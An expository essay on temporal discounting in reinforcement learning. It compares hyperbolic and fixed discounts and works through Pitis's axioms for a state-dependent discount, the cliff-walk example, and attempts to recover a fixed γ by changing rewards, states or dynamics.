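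An agent that updates need not grow patient about everything. If a new stranger makes it an offer every week, it may learn little about the next stranger from the reliability of the last, so it should start near the original k each time. It would keep choosing immediate payment over promises, but this isn't a reversal, because each offer is new and the agent never planned to trust it.

The weights of this kind of discount, 1/(1+kt), add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 per step forever has infinite value. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that values stay finite when the belief about the risk is a gamma distribution with a shape parameter above 1. For example, a shape parameter of 2 gives the weights 1/(1+t/β)², which have a finite sum. The exponential belief has a shape parameter of exactly 1, so it doesn't meet this condition. It gives so much probability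 to negligible risks that the expected duration of the process is infinite, so an agent with this belief needs tasks that end.

A defender of fixed discounting may reply that none of this concerns time preference. The agent in the example discounts later rewards because they may not arrive, not because they would be worth less if they did. If its model of the world included that risk, it could use γ = 1 for everything else. That is right, but it also removes one of the usual reasons for a fixed γ below 1, since a known and constant risk would move into the model too.

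### Agents that learn with a hyperbolic discount

Consistency would matter less if learning algorithms could handle only fixed discounts. The Bellman equation discounts the value of the next state by a constant factor γ, and a hyperbolic discount has no such factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) worked around this in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. The average of γ^(kt) over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1+kt), so a hyperbolic value is an average of ordinary values with different fixed discounts. Their agent learns a limited number of these by standard methods and combines them in a weighted sum.

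Fedus and colleagues tested the method in a simple world called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i. In each test episode, the agent risks dying at every step, at a rate it can't observe, which averages 0.05. The true value of path i is then i/(1+0.05i²). The agents trained without this risk and relied on the discount to account for it.

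The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best of the fixed discounts. At γ = 0.975, an agent with a fixed discount still picked the best path, so the error did not affect its choice as long as that path was available. But no fixed γ ranks all the paths correctly. Ranking path 3 (worth 2.07) above path 7 (2.03) requires γ below 0.9791, while ranking path 9 (1.78) above path 2 (1.67) requires γ above 0.9806.

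The hyperbolic agent had the advantage of using the true average risk and the correct form of its distribution. When it assumed half the true average, its error rose to 0.814, higher than that of the best fixed discount. When the risk instead followed a uniform distribution with the same average, the agent assumed the wrong form. A fixed discount of γ = 0.975 then did nearly as well, with an error of 0.266 against the hyperbolic agent's 0.235. But at γ = 0.99 the error was 4.029, so choosing a good fixed discount also requires information about the risk.

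The hyperbolic agent outperformed Rainbow, a strong existing program, on 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then built a version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single fixed discount. It performed nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to have come from learning over several horizons at once. This supports the view of the discount as a tool for learning, but it isn't evidence that an Atari player should value future rewards hyperbolically. That isn't surprising, since the games have little of the unknown risk that would justify doing so.

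Pathworld involves only one decision, so it can't show whether an agent keeps to its plans. In longer tasks, an agent that applies 1/(1+kt) afresh at every step behaves like the naive gym member. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* criticises the method for this, because its policy doesn't change with the time that has passed. In principle, an agent that combines several fixed discounts can avoid the problem by multiplying the weight on each γ by that γ after every step it survives, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If it started with equal weights on 0.9 and 0.99, it would have 72% of the weight on 0.99 after ten steps. This is the same Bayesian updating as before, and it keeps the agent consistent provided all the values it combines describe the same future behaviour.

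*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* makes the value depend on both the state and the time elapsed. At time t, the agent weights a reward at a later time τ by the probability of surviving until τ, given that it has survived until t. The paper derives the corresponding Bellman equation for continuous time and solves it approximately with a neural network.

In one of the paper's two simulated problems, the agent receives an income and can spend it or invest it. It spends at first, when it may not last long, and starts to invest as its estimate of that risk falls. In the other, it goes to a small reward nearby, waits there, and later sets off for a larger one further away. The paper calls these switches preference reversals, but they are not reversals in the sense used here, because the agent could have announced at the start that it would switch if it lasted long enough.

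The method needs a model of the world and a limited set of actions, and according to the paper, it will probably be slow in problems with many states. These are serious limits for a general-purpose agent.

### Is fixed discounting a rule of reason?

Callender thinks that rationality doesn't require even individual people to discount at a fixed rate. He builds the strongest case he can for such a requirement, from a principle against arbitrary preferences and an argument that people who discount in other ways do worse by their own standards. He then rejects that case and concludes that discounting at a changing rate is often rational.

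Part of Callender's reason is that the standard model treats time unlike anything else. It applies one conversion factor to every kind of good and to each successive period. Nobody expects all goods to gain value at a single rate per pound, or to lose it at a single rate per mile. People have various reasons to care less about distant things, and Callender suggests that their reasons for caring less about later things are just as varied. If so, researchers should ask what circumstances make someone's discounting sensible before they try to correct it.

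His later paper, *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), looks for a better foundation. Callender grants that stationarity has little appeal on its own, and derives it from two premises he takes from temporal neutrality, the view that when something happens shouldn't matter in itself. This helps the defender, who no longer has to treat stationarity as obvious. But a critic can now ask why someone who accepts temporal neutrality should discount at all.

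*'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021), a reply to Callender's original article, agrees that if discounting is rational at all, then discounting at a changing rate is too. But it denies that discounting is rational and proposes a discount rate of zero as the standard. On this view, the dispute over the shape of the discount curve is irrelevant, because any discounting is a mistake.

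Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting*, defends the principle against arbitrary preferences and rejects Callender's claim that it applies only to pure time preferences. If Smartt is right, an agent needs a reason to treat two dates differently. That would rule out weights assigned to particular dates for no reason, but an agent could still become more patient as it learns that its situation is safe, since evidence about risk is a reason.

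People may also have reason to discount because they change over the years, so less of their present self will be there to enjoy a later benefit. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best justification available, but argues that its standard version supports only a kind of discounting that other people could exploit. The justification would also be hard to extend to an assistant whose plans benefit the household rather than the assistant itself. Changes in the assistant give it no reason to care less about the household's future.

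For an agent that serves people, the argument from consistency therefore supports a fixed discount if nothing but delay should affect a reward's weight. This doesn't determine the value of γ, and the critics most committed to neutrality would set it to 1. The board-game programs did this without trouble because their games end, but an agent that runs a building's heating would again have to compare infinite totals.

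## Can a fixed discount express every consistent preference?

Strotz's theorem derives a fixed discount from consistency by assuming that only delay affects a reward's weight. But an agent's actions change its situation, and some situations may give it good reason to care more or less about what comes next. Pitis dropped the assumption about delay and used consistency and the usual axioms for choice under risk to derive a discount Γ that may vary with the state and action.

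### What the agent ranks

Before stating axioms about preferences, one has to decide what is being compared. Pitis objects to the seemingly obvious choice of trajectories (complete records of the states an agent visited and the actions it took) because they leave out what might have happened instead. Suppose one delivery robot crosses a busy road without looking and arrives safely, while another waits for a gap and arrives a minute later. The first has the better record, but nobody would want it to cross that way again. Someone comparing the two records could rank them either way, depending on whether they judged the outcomes or the actions.

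Policies alone are no better, because a preference between two policies can depend on where the agent starts. Pitis therefore uses prospects. A prospect is a state and the policy the agent follows from there. It includes everything that might happen, each with its probability, so the careless robot's prospect includes the collisions.

This choice requires what Pitis calls Markov preference, the assumption that an agent's ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or on what happened before. People often violate it. Someone who ate lobster last night may rank tonight's dinners differently. Pitis solves this by putting the relevant history into the state, so that two histories count as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of policies. This works in theory, but a world with a few states may then need infinitely many.

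It is also hard to ask people about their preferences between prospects. An agent in the kitchen only chooses between policies that start in the kitchen, but the axioms also cover comparisons between a policy that starts there and one that starts on the stairs. Pitis asks us to imagine choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing which situation we will be in. He concedes that there is no obvious way to measure such preferences.

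### The seven axioms

The first four axioms are about lotteries, which give the agent one of several prospects with known probabilities:

1. **Asymmetry.** An agent that prefers p to q doesn't also prefer q to p.
2. **Negative transitivity.** If it doesn't prefer p to q, and doesn't prefer q to r, then it doesn't prefer p to r.
3. **Independence.** If it prefers p to q, it also prefers a gamble between p and r to the same gamble with q in place of p.
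4. **Continuity.** If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse. This rules out prospects so good or bad that no probability can offset them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies such axioms exactly when its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. If p, q and r have utilities of 100, 60 and 0, the agent is indifferent between getting q for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of p and a 40% chance of r.

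The other three axioms are about plans:

5. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** Two policies are equally good in a state if they lead to the same process from there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
6. **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks two plans that begin with the same action just as it will rank the rest of those plans after taking the action, before it sees the result.
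7. **Horizon continuity.** Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching as n grows.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) can drop the fifth axiom because it defines a prospect as the process itself, so two policies that lead to the same process are the same prospect.

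### Why the discount can vary

Pitis's main result, which he calls Theorem 3, is that these axioms imply a version of the Bellman equation:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

Here U is utility, and aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π. The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick a state s and an action a, and consider every plan that starts with a in s. These plans differ only in the policy Π that comes afterwards.
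2. Before acting, the agent ranks the plans by U(s, aΠ). After acting, it ranks the remaining policies by E[U(s′, Π)], their expected utility from the next state.
3. By dynamic consistency, the two rankings are the same. They also agree about lotteries, because a policy may itself involve chance.
4. Two utilities that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. So U(s, aΠ) equals E[U(s′, Π)] multiplied by some positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier is Γ(s, a) and the constant is R(s, a).

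The argument treats each state and action separately, so their multipliers need not be equal. Pitis also proves that ordinary MDPs with a fixed γ below 1 satisfy all seven axioms. A fixed discount is therefore one consistent way to value the future, but the axioms do not require it.

This is compatible with what Lattimore and Hutter proved about consistency. With a variable Γ, a reward's weight is the product of the discounts leading to it. After its first step, the agent divides the weights of all remaining rewards by the same Γ, as their condition requires.

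### Three paths along a cliff

To show that the difference matters, Pitis describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. It can step down one level at a time but can't climb back up. He assigns utilities to seven plans. The last column gives their values in a model with γ = 0.9 and one state for each path:

| Plan | Utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
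| Stay low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Step from middle to low | 80 | 80 |
| Go straight down from high to low | 70 | 70 |
| Wait one step in the middle, then step down | 70 | 70 |
| Wait one step on the high path, then go straight down | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 0 | −20 |

The first five plans determine the rewards. Waiting a step in the middle turns a prospect worth 80 into one worth 70, so with a discount of 0.9 the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path it must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeating these rewards forever gives −2/0.1 = −20 for staying in the middle and −3/0.1 = −30 for staying high. The model therefore wrongly ranks staying in the middle above staying high.

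Changing γ doesn't help. The rewards for waiting are 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path, a difference of 10 − 10γ. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the difference in value between waiting forever on each path. For every γ below 1, the middle path is therefore worth 10 more than the high path, when it should be worth 50 less.

Pitis gives a set of rewards and variable discounts that fits all seven utilities:

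| Move | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| High to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

For example, staying high forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting there once before going down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. These two utilities determine R and Γ for staying high, and two others determine them for staying in the middle. A fixed γ would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.875, even if the other three rows contained different numbers.

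The ranking error also affects a choice the agent could actually face. From the high path, it can stay there or step down to the middle and remain there. With the rewards and discounts in the table, staying is worth 50 and stepping down is worth −2. The model with γ = 0.9 values them at −30 and −20, so it ranks stepping down above staying.

### Is the order enough?

A defender could reply that an agent needs to rank plans correctly but doesn't need their exact values. This works if we consider only the seven plans. With γ = 0.5 and a reward of 50 for staying low, 32 for staying high and 30 for each of the other moves, the plans are worth 100, 80, 70, 70, 67, 64 and 60, which is the correct order.

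The reply fails when the agent can wait twice. With the variable discounts, waiting two steps in the middle before stepping down is worth 0.875 × 70 = 61.25, slightly more than the 60 for waiting once on the high path and then going down. In both cases, the agent has a prospect worth 70 after the first wait, so the middle is better for that one step, even though the high path is better for staying forever.

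No fixed γ allows both. If staying on a path forever is worth F, then spending one step on it before a prospect worth v is worth (1 − γ)F + γv. So when the same v follows, a step on the path with the higher F is always worth more. This argument against a fixed γ is stronger than Pitis's proof because it uses only how the plans are ranked.

The strength of preferences still matters when an agent faces risk. The model with γ = 0.5 assigns a value of 70 both to waiting one step in the middle before stepping down and to tossing a coin to decide whether to step down now or stay in the middle forever. Under the true utilities, the first is worth 70 and the second is worth 40.

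### Could anyone reasonably have these preferences?

Pitis says only that the cliff utilities don't look irrational at a glance. They look more natural if Γ is the chance of surviving each step. Suppose the high path has a view worth 25 per step, but each step carries a 50% risk of a fatal fall. The middle path has no view and a 12.5% risk. The low path is pleasant, worth 10 per step, and has a 10% risk. Stepping down is unpleasant and also carries a 10% risk.

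The utilities are the total enjoyment the walker can expect before dying. A walker who will soon reach the low path has a lot of enjoyment to lose, so if they have to wait, they should wait in the middle. A walker who will never go down has less to lose and should choose the view.

On this reading, a defender of fixed discounting can also model the danger as part of the environment instead of as a discount. With a fourth state for being dead, γ = 0.9 fits all the utilities if staying high leads to that state with probability 4/9, staying in the middle leads to it with probability 1/36, and the other moves never do. The cliff example therefore shows only that a fixed discount can't fit these utilities with three states.

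If the walker is in no danger, the fourth state describes a death that never happens. But then the preferences are harder to defend, because it isn't clear why a step on the high path should halve the importance of everything after it.

Γ can also vary when there is no danger. The assistant described earlier takes steps of different lengths, so a discount of 1% per day gives a Γ of about 0.93 for waiting a week and almost exactly 1 for sending a message. Steps often differ in length or risk, so preferences that call for a variable Γ are not rare, even if the cliff example is unusual.

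### When Γ is greater than 1

So far every Γ has been below 1, but the theorem requires only that it be positive. Pitis illustrates this by changing the cliff so that an agent trying to stay high trips half the time and slides to the middle. He raises Γ for this action to 1.2. If the agent steps down to the low path after tripping, the utility X of trying to stay high satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

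This gives X = 182.5. The utility is finite because the agent stays on the high path only half the time, so each attempt multiplies X by 0.6. If the agent never tripped, the rewards would grow by 20% per step forever and horizon continuity would fail. Whether a Γ of 1.2 is acceptable therefore depends on the environment's dynamics as well as the agent's preferences.

Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had derived similar equations in 1976 and 1983, but concluded that the discount could never exceed 1. Pitis reconstructs their argument as follows:

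1. Every trajectory has a utility, and all these utilities lie within some limit.
2. Suppose that some action has a Γ above 1. Repeating it forever would give an infinite total unless its reward were zero, so its reward must be zero.
3. Put this action in front of any trajectory with a utility other than zero. This multiplies the utility by Γ.
4. Put it in front again and again, and the utility eventually passes any limit, which contradicts the first step.

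Pitis rejects the first step. In his framework, the axioms apply to prospects, and trajectories are valued only afterwards, by adding up their rewards. Even if every possible trajectory had to have a limited utility, some of the trajectories in the argument might be impossible. For example, a chess player can't open with the same pawn move over and over, so that sequence doesn't need a utility.

This is a good answer for actions an agent can take only a few times. It doesn't cover the tripping agent, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of staying high for 20 steps and collecting nearly 4,700 units. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good a life can be would still reject that example.

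Economists already use discounts that vary with the state and sometimes exceed 1. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, cite a study of government spending in which the discount factor temporarily rises to 1.02. They prove that the standard results still hold if, for some number of steps n, the expected product of n successive discounts is below 1 from every starting state. A discount that alternates between 1.02 and 0.95 meets this condition, because any two successive values multiply to 0.969. Value iteration still converges, although a single sweep may increase the error.

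In their model, however, the agent can't influence the discount. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) extends the theory to discounts that depend on the action and the next state as well.

Pitis returned to the subject in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), now calling actions with Γ above 1 "amplifying" and giving investments as an example. The paper studies agents that choose better actions more often but never rule any action out, a common design in reinforcement learning. These agents also place some value on having a choice.

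In one example, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a Γ of 0.5, and a risky action has a reward of −25 and a Γ of 2. An agent that always picks the best action stays safe and gets a value of 20. If the agent favours better actions too weakly, the equation for its value has no finite solution, because the agent takes the risky action too often and that action doubles the weight of the future.

Horizon continuity rules out this example because repeating the risky action makes the future matter more and more. Pitis proves that, under a technical condition, the problem disappears when the axiom holds. A designer who wants to allow Γ above 1 must check that no policy can keep making the future matter more, which is hard when the agent's tasks are unknown. Keeping Γ below 1 avoids this check but excludes some preferences.

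### Other arguments for a variable discount

Before Pitis gave his axioms, *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) proposed a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on the state, the action and the next state. White's reasons were practical. A discount of 0 on one transition ends an episode without changing the environment, so episodic and continuing tasks can use the same algorithms and proofs.

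White tested the idea on a simulated taxi that loses 1 point per step and a little more for each turn, with the turn penalty doubled when a passenger is on board. With a discount of 0.1 at the pick-up and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi lost 7.7 points over its trip. With a discount of 0 at the pick-up, it did not account for which way it would be facing afterwards and lost 8 points.

Some constant discounts did worse still and failed to complete trips, but White attributes this to numerical imprecision and says that a constant discount should in theory find the best route. Because White scored the routes by total cost, the experiment supports a variable discount as a tool for learning but doesn't show that anyone's preferences require one.

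*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from preferences over trajectories and reaches almost the same equation as Pitis. It adds to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms a condition called memorylessness: the past doesn't affect how someone ranks possible futures. Together, these axioms give each transition a reward and a positive multiplier. A stronger condition, additivity, is needed to make every multiplier 1. So the variable discount doesn't depend on Pitis's choice to use prospects rather than trajectories.

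*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines when a goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the agent's whole history. For a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, the paper adds an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It requires that placing a transition t before two futures A and B multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

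One can measure γ(t) by asking about gambles. Suppose a person is indifferent between these two:

- a chance of 1/(1+γ(t)) of getting t followed by A, and otherwise B
- a chance of 1/(1+γ(t)) of getting t followed by B, and otherwise A

In the cliff example, let t be a step on the high path, let A be going straight down from there, and let B be staying high forever. A is worth 70 and B is worth 50. Putting t first lowers A's value to 60 and leaves B's at 50. With γ(t) = 0.5, the probability is 2/3, and both gambles are worth 56.7. No other value of γ(t) makes the gambles equal in value. For a step in the middle, the same method gives a discount of 0.875.

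In this approach, the person's preferences determine the discount, so the designer doesn't choose it. But Bowling and colleagues assume the upper limit of 1 as part of the axiom rather than derive it. They prove that, given the other axioms, this one is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. Their algorithm for constructing the rewards and discounts from a person's preferences has a running time that grows only slightly faster than the number of observation–action pairs. However, a household assistant could have billions of these pairs, and the person would have to judge gambles over them.

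A fixed discount requires the further condition that the same γ balances the gambles for every transition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this "Fixed Discount Indifference". Anyone who argues that rationality requires fixed discounting has to defend this condition. It is plausible if all steps last equally long and carry the same risk, but it isn't obvious otherwise.

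Recent work has adopted the variable discount without settling this question. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits White and Pitis with the formal basis for the variable discount, but develops discounts that depend on time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Pitis for an axiomatic interpretation of the discount that reinforcement learning researchers tune. His axioms provide one for discounting in general, but they don't support the single constant factor that most of those researchers use.

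### Do the axioms hold?

The first two axioms together require an agent to be able to compare any two prospects, a property called completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions this requirement and suggests that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure.

Incomparability is different from indifference. Suppose someone can't choose between a career in law and one in music. A small rise in the lawyer's salary probably wouldn't make them prefer law to music. This violates negative transitivity, because they don't prefer better-paid law to music, or music to law at the original salary, but they do prefer better-paid law to law at the original salary.

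Abel and colleagues also object that independence excludes some sensible attitudes to risk. For example, Bowling and colleagues show that limits on risk can violate the axiom. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 1%. Plan A makes 10 deliveries with a 1% risk, and plan B makes 20 with a 1.5% risk, so the firm chooses A. Now suppose the firm will toss a coin and cancel all deliveries if it lands heads. A then averages 5 deliveries with a 0.5% risk, and B averages 10 with a 0.75% risk. Both plans are now within the limit, so the firm prefers B, but independence requires its preference to be the same with or without the coin toss.

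Continuity fails if one goal takes absolute priority over another, for example if no number of deliveries could justify any increase in the risk of a death. A single number can't represent priorities of this kind. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for MDPs that have them.

Pitis has since narrowed the independence axiom. In his 2026 paper, it applies to chance events in the world but not to the agent's own random choices, because being able to choose may be worth more than having the choice made by lottery. He writes that the proof of Theorem 3 still applies. However, the proof requires dynamic consistency to cover lotteries between plans, because agreement on how to rank individual plans wouldn't determine Γ.

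These objections weaken Pitis's case for Γ as a general model of rational preference, but they don't support fixed discounting. Every MDP with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, so a fixed discount can't express preferences that violate any of them. In his 2023 paper, Pitis acknowledges that independence and dynamic consistency are controversial, but points out that the standard model in reinforcement learning assumes even more. If the courier firm's safety limit is reasonable, it is another preference that no fixed γ can express with the same states and a single reward.

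## Can the fixed discount be rescued by rewriting the reward, the states or the dynamics?

No fixed γ fits the cliff walker's preferences as long as the model has one state per path and uses the real transition probabilities. A defender of fixed discounting doesn't have to accept those restrictions, because designers write the rewards, decide what a state records and choose the transition probabilities that the agent plans with. They can try to move the variation in Γ into any of these and keep γ fixed. The cliff example is a good test of such repairs because its discounts are known: 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for the other moves.

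### A new reward

Pitis supplies the first repair himself, as Theorem 6 of his 2019 paper. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function keeps the best policy best and gives it the right value. He calls the resulting model the optimizing MDP. Its reward is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

where U*(s, a) is the true utility of taking action a and then following the best policy, and U*(s′) is the best utility available from the next state. The proof is short:

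1. Adding γE[U*(s′)] to this reward gives U*(s, a) again, so the true utilities satisfy the Bellman equation for R and γ.
2. Only one set of values satisfies that equation, so the model's best values are the true best utilities.
3. The action with the highest true utility in each state therefore also has the highest value, and the best policy stays the same.

On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the formula gives the same rewards as before for waiting a step, −2 in the middle and −3 on the high path. It also gives −2 for stepping down from the high path, −10 for stepping from the middle to the low path and 10 for staying low. With these rewards the agent goes straight down, and the model's values for this are correct, at 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle.

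*Reward Tweaking* (2020) pursued a similar idea for agents whose designers care about the undiscounted total but discount for numerical reasons. For a given γ, it looks for a new reward that leads the discounting agent to a higher total of the original rewards. The earlier row of six states, where an agent with γ = 0.9 never set off for its goal, shows how this can work. Neither paper discusses that example, but Pitis's formula applies to it if the undiscounted total counts as the true utility. The best undiscounted total is −15 from state 0 and −14 from state 1, so the first step towards the goal gets a new reward of −15 + 0.9 × 14 = −2.4, and staying put gets −16 + 0.9 × 15 = −2.5. With these rewards, the discounted value of staying forever is −25 and that of going is −15, so the agent sets off.

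But a designer needs the best totals from every state to write these rewards, and anyone who has them has already solved the problem. For example, when γ = 0, the formula reduces to R = U*(s, a), and an agent that considers only its next reward behaves perfectly. Theorem 6 applies equally well to γ = 0 and γ = 0.9, so it is hardly an argument for either value.

Reproducing the best policy is also a weak test. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, and for any γ, every policy is optimal under some reward. Reproducing a ranking of policies is harder. In one small environment with four deterministic policies, reward functions can produce only six of the 12 strict rankings the paper considers.

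### Policies that fall short of the best

Pitis points out that an agent may never find its best policy. Humans, the only general-purpose agents he knows of, certainly don't. His Theorem 7 therefore works out how far the optimizing MDP misjudges other policies when the number of states is finite:

u* − u = (I − ΓT)⁻¹(I − γT)(v* − v)

Here u lists a policy's true utility from each state and v lists its value in the model, while u* and v* are the same lists for the best policy. T holds the policy's transition probabilities, Γ its discounts, and I is the identity matrix. The left side is what the policy really loses compared with the best one, and v* − v is what it loses according to the model. For a policy that stays in one state forever, the matrices become single numbers:

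true loss = (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ) × loss in the model

In the model, staying high has a value of −30, which is 100 below the best policy from there. The multiplier is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the true loss is 20 and the true utility is 50. Staying in the middle has a value of −20, also 100 below the best, but its multiplier is 0.1/0.125 = 0.8, so the true loss is 80 and the true utility is 0. The two policies therefore have the same loss in the model, but their true losses differ by a factor of four.

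Suppose a walker has to choose between the middle and the high path and then stay there. In the optimizing MDP, the middle path has a value of −20 and the high path −30, so the optimal choice is the middle path, even though its utility is 0 and the high path's is 50.

A less extreme version shows how far from the best policy the walker has to be before the order goes wrong. Let the walker choose a path, wait there for some number of steps and then go straight down:

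| Steps of waiting | High, true utility | Middle, true utility | High, value in the model | Middle, value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| Forever | 50 | 0 | −30 | −20 |

Pitis gives the true utilities for up to three steps and the model's values for waiting forever. The other figures follow from his rewards and discounts. The model always puts the middle path 10 ahead, which is the right order only for up to three steps of waiting.

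A designer who knew that the walker couldn't go down could apply Theorem 6 again to the smaller problem. Staying high would then get a reward of 50 − 45 = 5 and staying in the middle a reward of 0, which puts them in the right order. But the designer would have to write a new reward each time a path closes or opens, while the original table of R and Γ stays correct.

However, Theorem 7 can give the defender a useful guarantee. Pitis notes that the direction of the model's error depends on the sign of Γ − γ. If Γ never exceeds γ, every policy's utility is at least its value in the model. Since the model's value for the best policy is correct, no policy falls further short of the best in utility than it does in the model. An agent within 5 units of the best value is therefore within 5 units of the best utility. Pitis doesn't draw this conclusion, probably because he allows Γ to exceed 1, in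 which case no γ below 1 can meet the condition.

The cliff example shows why the condition matters. With γ = 0.8, which is below some of the true discounts, the optimizing MDP underestimates the loss from staying in the middle as 50 when it is 80. A very high γ avoids this underestimate but exaggerates other losses. At γ = 0.99, staying high appears to lose 1,000 units when it loses 20. The guarantee also doesn't help the walker who has to choose a level, because both available policies are far from the best.

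### Rewards written for a different γ

An engineer may be tempted to change γ but keep a reward written for the old value. This is fairly safe in the cliff example. With the rewards written for γ = 0.9, the agent still goes straight down at any γ above 0.4.

Skalse and Abate show that a designer who infers the reward from someone's behaviour can't count on it to make up for a wrong fixed discount. They judge the inferred reward by whether it has the same best policies as the true one and whether it ranks all policies the same way. If the designer assumes the wrong fixed discount, the standard methods can fail on both counts in any environment where an agent might have to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. This is true even if the assumed discount is nearly right.

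To see why, suppose each state s has an arbitrary number Φ(s), and we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. With discount γ, the additions cancel over a whole path except for the −Φ of the starting state, so they don't affect the behaviour of someone with that discount. For an agent whose discount is lower by 0.001, they leave an extra 0.001 × Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is a million in some state, the agent gets a spurious reward of 1,000 each time it enters that state. The person's behaviour doesn't rule out any choice of Φ, so the error has no limit.

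### A running factor in the state

The second repair adds a number y to the state to record how much discounting has already taken place. This number starts at 1, and after each move the agent multiplies it by Γ/γ for that move. The agent always receives y × R instead of the original reward R. After t steps, y equals the product of the true discounts divided by γ^t. The fixed discount multiplies the reward by γ^t, so the powers of γ cancel, leaving only that product. The fixed-γ sum therefore equals the true utility for every policy.

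On the high path with γ = 0.9, y goes from 1 to 0.556 to 0.309, so the agent receives 25, then 13.89, then 7.72. Discounting turns these into 25, 12.5 and 6.25, and the whole series adds up to 50. Staying in the middle earns nothing, so its value is correctly 0. The walker who has to choose a level now takes the high path.

Pitis proposed a factor of this kind in his 2023 paper, for an agent with several objectives, but didn't apply it to the cliff. It needs one extra number per objective. Storing the agent's recent history instead can make the number of states grow exponentially. With three states and two actions, ten steps of history could mean about 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million.

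Control engineers use a similar technique. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) studies systems that should keep a discounted cost low while obeying an undiscounted safety limit. This mismatch can make the best action depend on the time, so the paper adds a state variable that stores the effect of the discount.

Bowling and colleagues go further and let the designer do all the discounting. The designer multiplies each reward by the discounts so far and sends the agent the result, and the agent adds up what it receives. This is the running factor with γ = 1. On the high path the agent would receive 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on. They chose this because it keeps the usual interface, in which the agent receives a reward but no separate discount, though they mention sending both as an alternative.

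Pre-discounted rewards make learning harder. The first step on the high path gives a reward of 25, and the same step taken 20 moves later gives about 0.00002. An agent that observes only its position can't predict this difference. If it also observes y, it can, but it must learn separate values for the high path at y = 1, y = 0.5 and so on, even though the best action is the same each time.

The value of a state in the enlarged model is always y times its true utility, so the agent can avoid this duplication by dividing by y and storing a single number per state. That number satisfies U(s) = R + ΓE[U(s′)], the Bellman equation with a variable discount. Carrying out the second repair efficiently therefore means giving up the fixed discount it was meant to save.

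The factor can also grow without limit. In Pitis's example of the agent that trips half the time, staying high has a Γ of 1.2, so each successful step multiplies y by 1.2/0.9. After 20 successful steps in a row, y is about 315 and the next reward is nearly 7,900. The utility is still finite because such runs are rare, but the standard convergence proofs assume that rewards are bounded.

### Changing the odds

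The third repair alters the transition probabilities. Its simplest form is the earlier example of the walker who might die. After each move, the process continues with probability Γ/γ and otherwise ends with value zero. For staying high, that probability is 0.5/0.9, and the value is 25/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5/0.9) = 50. This works for any γ at least as large as every Γ. It fails for the tripping agent because 1.2/0.9 is greater than 1 and so can't be a probability.

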